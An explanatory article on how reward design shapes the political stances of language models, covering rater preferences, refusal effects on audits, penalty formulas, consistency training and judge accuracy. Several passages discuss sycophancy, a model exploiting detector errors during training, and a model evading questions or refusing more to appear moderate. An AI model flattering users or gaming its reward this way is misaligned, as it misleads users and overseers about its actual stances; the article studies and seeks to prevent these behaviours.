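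Safety rules can also make a model look moderate. A company may tell its raters to prefer neutral answers on politics, or write neutral examples for the model to imitate. The model then stays near the center whatever the raters' own views. The resulting reward does peak there, but because the peak comes from company policy, it doesn't show how people judge stances when they follow their own views. Such rules also limit the experiments outsiders can run. OpenAI's service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material.

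Refusals can distort the measurements in either direction. Suppose a model refuses half of all political questions and answers the rest with a strength of 0.8. Its average strength is 0.4 if the auditor counts refusals as neutral and 0.8 if the auditor leaves them out. Barmettler excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the referendum analysis because it refused 98% of the questions in the main version of the test. On the questionnaire, he replaced missing answers with the neutral midpoint. Neither choice is wrong, but a developer that trains its model to refuse more often could appear to have moderated it without changing any of the stances it takes when it answers.

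## Ways to keep a reward from favoring extremes, and their costs

A reward may favor extreme answers because raters want them, or because the reward model's training data has no examples of raters rejecting them. Better data can fix only the second problem. If raters want ever stronger answers, a developer who prefers milder ones has to change the reward itself and then defend the position the new reward favors.

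### Showing raters answers that are too strong

A model that hedges gives raters few strong answers to compare, and comparisons among mild answers reveal little about where a reward peaks, as the example of a line and a distant peak showed. Developers can learn much more by writing some strong answers themselves, including a few that go beyond the usual scale, such as one that calls for tripling the minimum wage overnight. If even firm supporters of a raise reject that answer, the reward must peak before it.

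The most informative pairs are two answers on the rater's own side that differ only in strength. In the health care experiment, 25.7% of voters chose the more intense candidate over the one closer to their own position. If mild supporters of a raise chose the stronger answer at the same rate, about 20 comparisons would be enough to show that they don't prefer it as a group. These pairs are hard to write, though. If developers use special instructions to produce the strong answers, those answers may share a style, and the reward model may learn to penalize the style instead of the strength.

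Developers could also ask raters whether a single answer is too weak, about right or too strong. An opponent of a raise may find even mild support too strong, so when raters come from both sides, the choices have to include a direction, such as "not supportive enough", "about right" and "too supportive".

These ratings translate directly into a reward. For a rater at v who judges by plain distance, utility is −|v − s|. It rises by one unit per unit of stance below v and falls at the same rate above v. The slope of the average utility at stance s is therefore

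share who say "not supportive enough" − share who say "too supportive".

Adding up these slopes along the scale gives a reward curve that peaks at the median rater's position, where as many raters ask for more support as for less. For the three raters at −0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, the peak is at 0.2. If the same raters judge by direction, two of the three ask for more support at every stance short of the end of the scale, so the slope is one third everywhere and the curve has no peak. A developer can tell from the curve which kind of raters they have, which they can't do with a reward fitted to mild comparisons.

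Such ratings are probably noisier than comparisons. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, cite research going back to 1927 that finds people judge more consistently when they compare two things than when they rate one. Raters may also call an answer too strong because that seems fair, then choose it over a milder one when they see both. A developer could collect both ratings and comparisons for some answers and check whether they agree.

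### Writing a target into the reward

A developer can also give the reward a peak that the raters didn't supply. Suppose the learned reward is k × s. Subtracting a penalty for distance from a target stance p gives

r = ks − c(s − p)²,

where c is the weight on the penalty. The slope is k − 2c(s − p), which is zero at

s = p + k/(2c).

The peak therefore lies beyond the target. With k = 0.4 and a target of 0, the peak is at 0.2 when c = 1 and at 0.05 when c = 4. A developer who doesn't know k can't predict where the model will end up. PAL, the ideal-point framework, also builds distance into the reward, but it learns the peak from raters' choices.

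A developer could instead reward the arguments an answer makes. Gaebler and colleagues score the arguments for each side separately, just as they score overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately, so a thorough answer doesn't look the same as an empty one. A developer who does this still has to decide how to combine the two scores. Suppose each side's score runs from 0 to 1:

| Answer develops | Minus the gap between sides | Total of both sides | Total minus the gap |
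|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One side | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing only the gap between the two sides' scores makes an empty answer as good as a thorough, balanced one. Rewarding only the total gives an answer credit for piling up arguments on one side. The total minus the gap equals twice the lower score, so an answer can gain only by improving the side it treats worse. That is a good incentive when both sides have a serious case, but when one doesn't, it rewards the model for padding a bad argument. An answer can also develop both sides fully and still end at a stance of 1, so a developer who wants mild conclusions as well needs a separate term for stance.

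### The smallest penalty that stops a behavior from growing

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that needs no target. It keeps the learned reward and subtracts just enough to stop training from making a chosen behavior more common than it was in the base policy. Their behavior is agreement with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Many policies agree no more often than the base policy, and Shapira and colleagues look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training on the reward r − λA produces it, where

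λ = max{0, (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(ηr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers.

The formula comes from requiring that training leave the odds of agreement unchanged. Training on r − λA multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(η(r − λA)), up to a constant, so it multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(−ηλ) × m₁/m₀. Setting this factor to 1 gives the λ above. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training on r alone already makes agreement rarer, so no penalty is needed.

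To see why no other policy does better when a penalty is necessary, call the penalized policy π_λ and the ordinary trained policy π*. For any policy π,

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_λ) + KL(π_λ ‖ π*) + ηλ × (average A under π_λ − average A under π).

The penalized policy agrees exactly as often as the base policy. If π agrees no more often than that, the last term can't be negative. The first term can't be negative either, so π is at least as far from π* as π_λ is.

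The right penalty depends on the optimization pressure, so a developer who changes the pressure has to recalculate the penalty. In the earlier case, agreement earns 1 and corrections usually earn 0 but occasionally 5. At very low pressure the penalty is 0.95, the gap in mean rewards. At η = 0.5 it is 0.79, and above η ≈ 1.05 it is zero, because optimization then favors the rare corrections that earn 5 over agreement even without a penalty.

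The proof also works when A is a graded score between 0 and 1, except for the formula for λ, which requires a yes-or-no behavior. For a graded score, a developer can search for λ instead, since increasing it never raises the average score. The penalty's effect then depends on whether the score measures stance or strength.

Suppose stance, s, follows the usual base policy (mean 0, standard deviation 0.2) and the reward is s + 0.1h, where h is the clarity of an answer in standard deviations. Firmer support tends to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.4. A penalty of 1 per unit of stance would cancel the direct reward for stance, but the model would still drift toward support because clearer answers tend to be more supportive. Stopping the drift takes a penalty of 1.2. At η = 10, the average gain in clarity is then 0.84 standard deviations, down from 1.8 without a penalty. Part of the lost clarity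 came only from taking firmer stances, but the penalty also removes some that the raters valued for itself.

If the developer penalizes strength instead, the model can still shift toward one side without becoming more extreme on average. With a reward of s and η = 20, a penalty of about 0.96 on |s| keeps the average strength at the base policy's 0.16, but the share of answers that support a raise grows from 50% to about 92%. A penalty on stance can let answers become more extreme, because firm answers on both sides can cancel out in the average. The developer needs both penalties to prevent both changes.

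Like the KL penalty, the correction does nothing about a base policy that is already strident or one-sided.

The method works only as well as the detector that supplies A. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe of the model's internal activity. They warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that a policy trained against a detector may exploit its errors. Gaebler and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalized sycophancy. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because even with a large penalty, the reward can favor a sycophantic answer that the judge mistakenly gave a low sycophancy score. They suggest averaging several gradings.

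Sycophancy is also impossible to identify reliably from one answer, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. Gaebler and colleagues' judge therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The same check could detect political mirroring, but it requires generating extra answers for each one scored.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts. This limits agreement only on average, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. The researchers did not test their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. That result shows that such a penalty can work, but not how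 much of the benefit of training it preserves.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

The midpoint reward that Phan and colleagues used is part of a method they call Political Consistency Training. They began with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 topics with a clear left and right side. For each topic, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two answers to the request "Tell me about" that topic, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. These were the anchors for the judge, which was also Gemini. Its scores for balance and helpfulness translate into rewards as follows:

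| Answer | Balance factor | Helpfulness factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and balanced | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Helpful, slightly slanted | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Helpful, clearly slanted | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the helpfulness factor, a helpful answer with a slight slant scores higher than a balanced but evasive one. The evasive answer still scores higher than a helpful one with a clear slant, so a model that couldn't remove that slant would do better to evade the question.

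The 500 prompts with the helpfulness-only reward asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is. The reward ranged from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. Used alone, it would lead the model to argue whatever the prompt asked for, whether or not it treated the two sides alike.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on this mixture and tested it on 50 pairs of counterparts, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 scored how similarly the model treated the two members of a pair (sentiment consistency) and how helpful each answer was (helpfulness consistency).

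| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best other model | 47.4% | 87.6% |

Both scores rose, whereas Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness had raised one of Claude's scores and lowered the other. The exact scores depend on the judge. Sentiment consistency after training was 45.2% when DeepSeek V4 Pro did the scoring, but the trained model had the best average of the two scores under all four judges. Those judges used the same list of manipulation techniques that guided the training, so they may miss techniques that the list omits.

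A model can treat both sides equally without being moderate. One that attacks gun control and gun rights equally fiercely is perfectly consistent. Only the anchored reward pulls a model toward the middle, and only over a limited range. The anchors are subtly slanted, because the prompts told Gemini to appear neutral, and an answer as slanted as an anchor already gets the lowest balance factor. An openly partisan answer can't score lower, so a model that started out fiercely partisan wouldn't raise its balance factor by becoming a little milder.

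The training also changed the model's policy preferences less than its language. When Phan and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of US policy proposals, its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0, on a scale where simulated preferences put Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5. The trained model still preferred mostly Democratic policies. This means that a balanced tone is weak evidence of a balanced stance. It isn't a failure of the method, which targeted how the model presents a topic.

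The balance the model learns also depends on the anchors. If the left anchor is at −0.8 and the right one at 0.4, the midpoint is −0.2. Phan and colleagues tested anchors from four models. More than half of GPT-5.5's pairs were too alike to be useful, while about 98% of Gemini's were usable. They checked whether the two anchors in a pair differ, but not whether they are equally far from neutral.

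### Several rewards instead of one

All of these methods produce a single reward for everyone. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several weighted rewards instead. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of rewards that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They prove that the number of rewards needed to keep the average squared error in those shares to ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

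Their training procedure adds one reward model at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. On four preference datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the share of annotators who preferred each response more closely than any single reward limited to a yes-or-no vote on each pair could. That comparison favors the sets, because a single Bradley-Terry reward predicts percentages and so can come closer to a 60–40 split than a yes-or-no vote can. The larger advantage of having several rewards is that each can be used to train a separate policy.

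Whether fitting more than one reward prevents extremes depends on how the raters judge. Suppose 60% of them support a raise, 40% oppose one, and all judge by direction. A single reward fitted to their choices rises toward strong support, and heavy optimization gives every user an answer at 1. Two rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one rising in each direction, match the raters' choices perfectly. But if the system picks a policy at random with those weights, 60% of users get an answer at 1 and 40% get one at −1, so both sides are represented but every answer is still extreme. If the two groups judge by distance instead, each reward peaks at its group's own position.

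Halpern and colleagues write that a system could instead show the user answers from several policies, merge them into one answer, or choose the policy that fits the user's declared preference. Merging could produce a balanced answer even from two extreme policies, but matching policies to users would make the system mirror their views again, as a sycophantic model does. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of rewards small partly to limit such echo chambers.

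They also prove that a developer can remove outlying rewards from a well-calibrated set with limited harm to its accuracy. But they define an outlier as a reward that disagrees with the population unusually often, which has little to do with strength. In the 60–40 example, the two rewards disagree with a random annotator 40% and 60% of the time, so neither is close to being an outlier, although both lead to an extreme.

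The comparisons also cannot always show which rewards a population holds. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair of the five minimum-wage answers. Half of them might want as much support as possible and the other half as much opposition, or half might prefer milder answers and the other half stronger ones. Any ranking combined equally with its exact reverse produces the same even splits. A set of rewards fitted to these data could therefore include one that favors the balanced answer or two that favor the extremes, and either set would be perfectly calibrated.

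The method needs labels from several annotators for each pair, which the makers of many datasets either don't collect or discard. Halpern and colleagues doubt that it suits highly contested questions. They write that a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer for those questions, though a neutral answer can still hide a biased framing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

Anthropic's published test of political even-handedness compares a model's responses to the two sides of a dispute, while OpenAI's published political test scores one response at a time. According to Phan and colleagues, a model does well on Anthropic's test if it helps both sides, or if it declines to help either when the request is unacceptable.

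A model that writes a fierce essay for whichever side asks can therefore do well on Anthropic's test. OpenAI's test is better suited to catching a strong stance that the model presents as its own, but Phan and colleagues note that it doesn't compare how helpful a model is across paired prompts. When they ran Anthropic's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90%, Grok 4.3 scored 53%, and the Qwen model they trained scored 98%. These scores don't measure how strong the models' stances are or indicate what reward the companies used in training.

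OpenAI has also published neutrality goals in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Anthropic adds its even-handedness instructions to every conversation on claude.ai, but not to requests that developers send directly to the model. The same model may therefore be more guarded on claude.ai than in another company's product.

### Can a judge find the middle?

A reward with a target requires a judge that can place an answer on the scale, while a reward that always rises requires only a judge that can tell which of two answers is stronger. Attia and Chudziak's results suggest that language models are much better at comparing than at placing. They asked seven models about eight Japanese and South Korean parties, using counts of how much of each party's manifesto dealt with a given issue. The models were right 58.1% of the time when asked which of four parties emphasized an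 issue most, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party. They were right only 22.4% of the time when asked to place one party on a four-level scale, worse than the 37.9% they would have scored by always choosing the lowest level.

The errors were mostly in one direction. The models rated an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the correct figure was 33.7%. A consistent error is worse for a reward than a random one because it moves the peak, while random errors make the peak less distinct. If a judge scores every answer 0.2 too supportive, it will train a model toward −0.2 when the target is 0.

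However, Attia and Chudziak tested how much parties wrote about an issue rather than which side they took. Their models also had to answer from memory, while a judge used in training can read the response it scores. When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. Phan and colleagues' anchors also help, because they let the judge place a response by comparing it with two examples. The anchors may be off-center, but people can inspect two texts more easily than a judge's idea of neutral.

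### Does the middle depend on the scale?

Even a perfect judge needs numbers for how far apart the answers are, and nobody knows whether "probably yes" is halfway between no verdict and "yes". *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a Danish voting-advice tool. Voters and candidates respond to 29 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the tool recommends the candidates whose answers are closest to the voter's. It assumes that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from neutral to "agree".

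Knudsen and colleagues varied the size of the outer step for 10,000 simulated voters at a time, based on the answers of 858 real candidates. With all answers unchanged, doubling the step changed the top candidate for 37.7% of voters and the top party for 21.9%. A smaller step favored candidates with strong stances and a larger one favored moderates, probably because most answers were moderate, so candidates with many strong answers differed in strength from more voters and a larger step penalized them more. But the overall shift between strong and moderate stances was only about 1%, and real voters may resemble the candidates less than the simulated voters did.

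The spacing between mild and strong answers can matter more when it is used to set a target. Suppose six people in ten mildly oppose a raise and four strongly support one. If mild answers count as 0.5 and strong ones as 1, the mean position is 0.1, slightly in favor. If strong answers should count as 0.6 instead, the mean is −0.06, slightly against. A developer who sets the target at the mean could therefore move it from support to opposition by changing a number that no one has measured.

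The median avoids this because it depends only on the order of the answers. In this example, the median is mild opposition no matter how far out the strong answers are placed. The ratings of single answers described above also lead to the median, and they require only an ordering of the answers, which is what models and people judge best. But the median can jump in a divided population. If two of the six opponents became strong supporters, it would move from mild opposition to strong support, skipping the balanced answer. A developer who prefers the mean can at least repeat the calculation with several spacings and check whether the target stays on the same side.

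### Is the middle true, and is it fair?

On a question of fact, the midpoint between two camps can be wrong. If the evidence shows that a small raise eliminates few jobs, an answer halfway between "few" and "many" is incorrect. Phan and colleagues' list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, which presents a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid. They argue that their training affects only the contested difference between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions unchanged. The anchors offer some protection, because the prompts told Gemini not to make incorrect claims, and an answer between two accurate texts can also be accurate. But two accurate texts can give a minor objection too much space, and the reward has no separate term for accuracy. A developer could add one, or use the midpoint only for questions that depend on values.

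Phan and colleagues also concede that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. It moves whenever a camp changes its position. If one party wants to keep a minimum wage of $8 and another wants $16, the midpoint is $12. If the first party then decides to abolish the minimum wage, the midpoint falls to $8, even if no voter has changed their mind. A reward tied to the midpoint therefore gives each camp a reason to take a more extreme position.

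A neutral answer may also favor existing policy. The question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" uses the current level as the starting point, and a reader who gets no verdict has no new reason to want a change. Because the law stays as it is unless people act, leaving readers undecided hurts supporters of a change more than opponents. Still, withholding a verdict isn't the same as recommending the current wage, and giving one would substitute the model's opinion for the reader's. Developers can also make answers depend less on the starting point by asking whether to raise the wage, whether to cut it and what it should be, then checking that the answers are consistent.

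Phan and colleagues suggest taking the target from a citizens' assembly instead of the midpoint. In an assembly, randomly selected people deliberate and recommend a policy. They may recommend a large change, so the target isn't tied to current law or to the parties' positions. Phan and colleagues also cite a method that simulates such an assembly with language models. This is much cheaper than convening people, but the simulated citizens may reintroduce the lean that the target is meant to correct.
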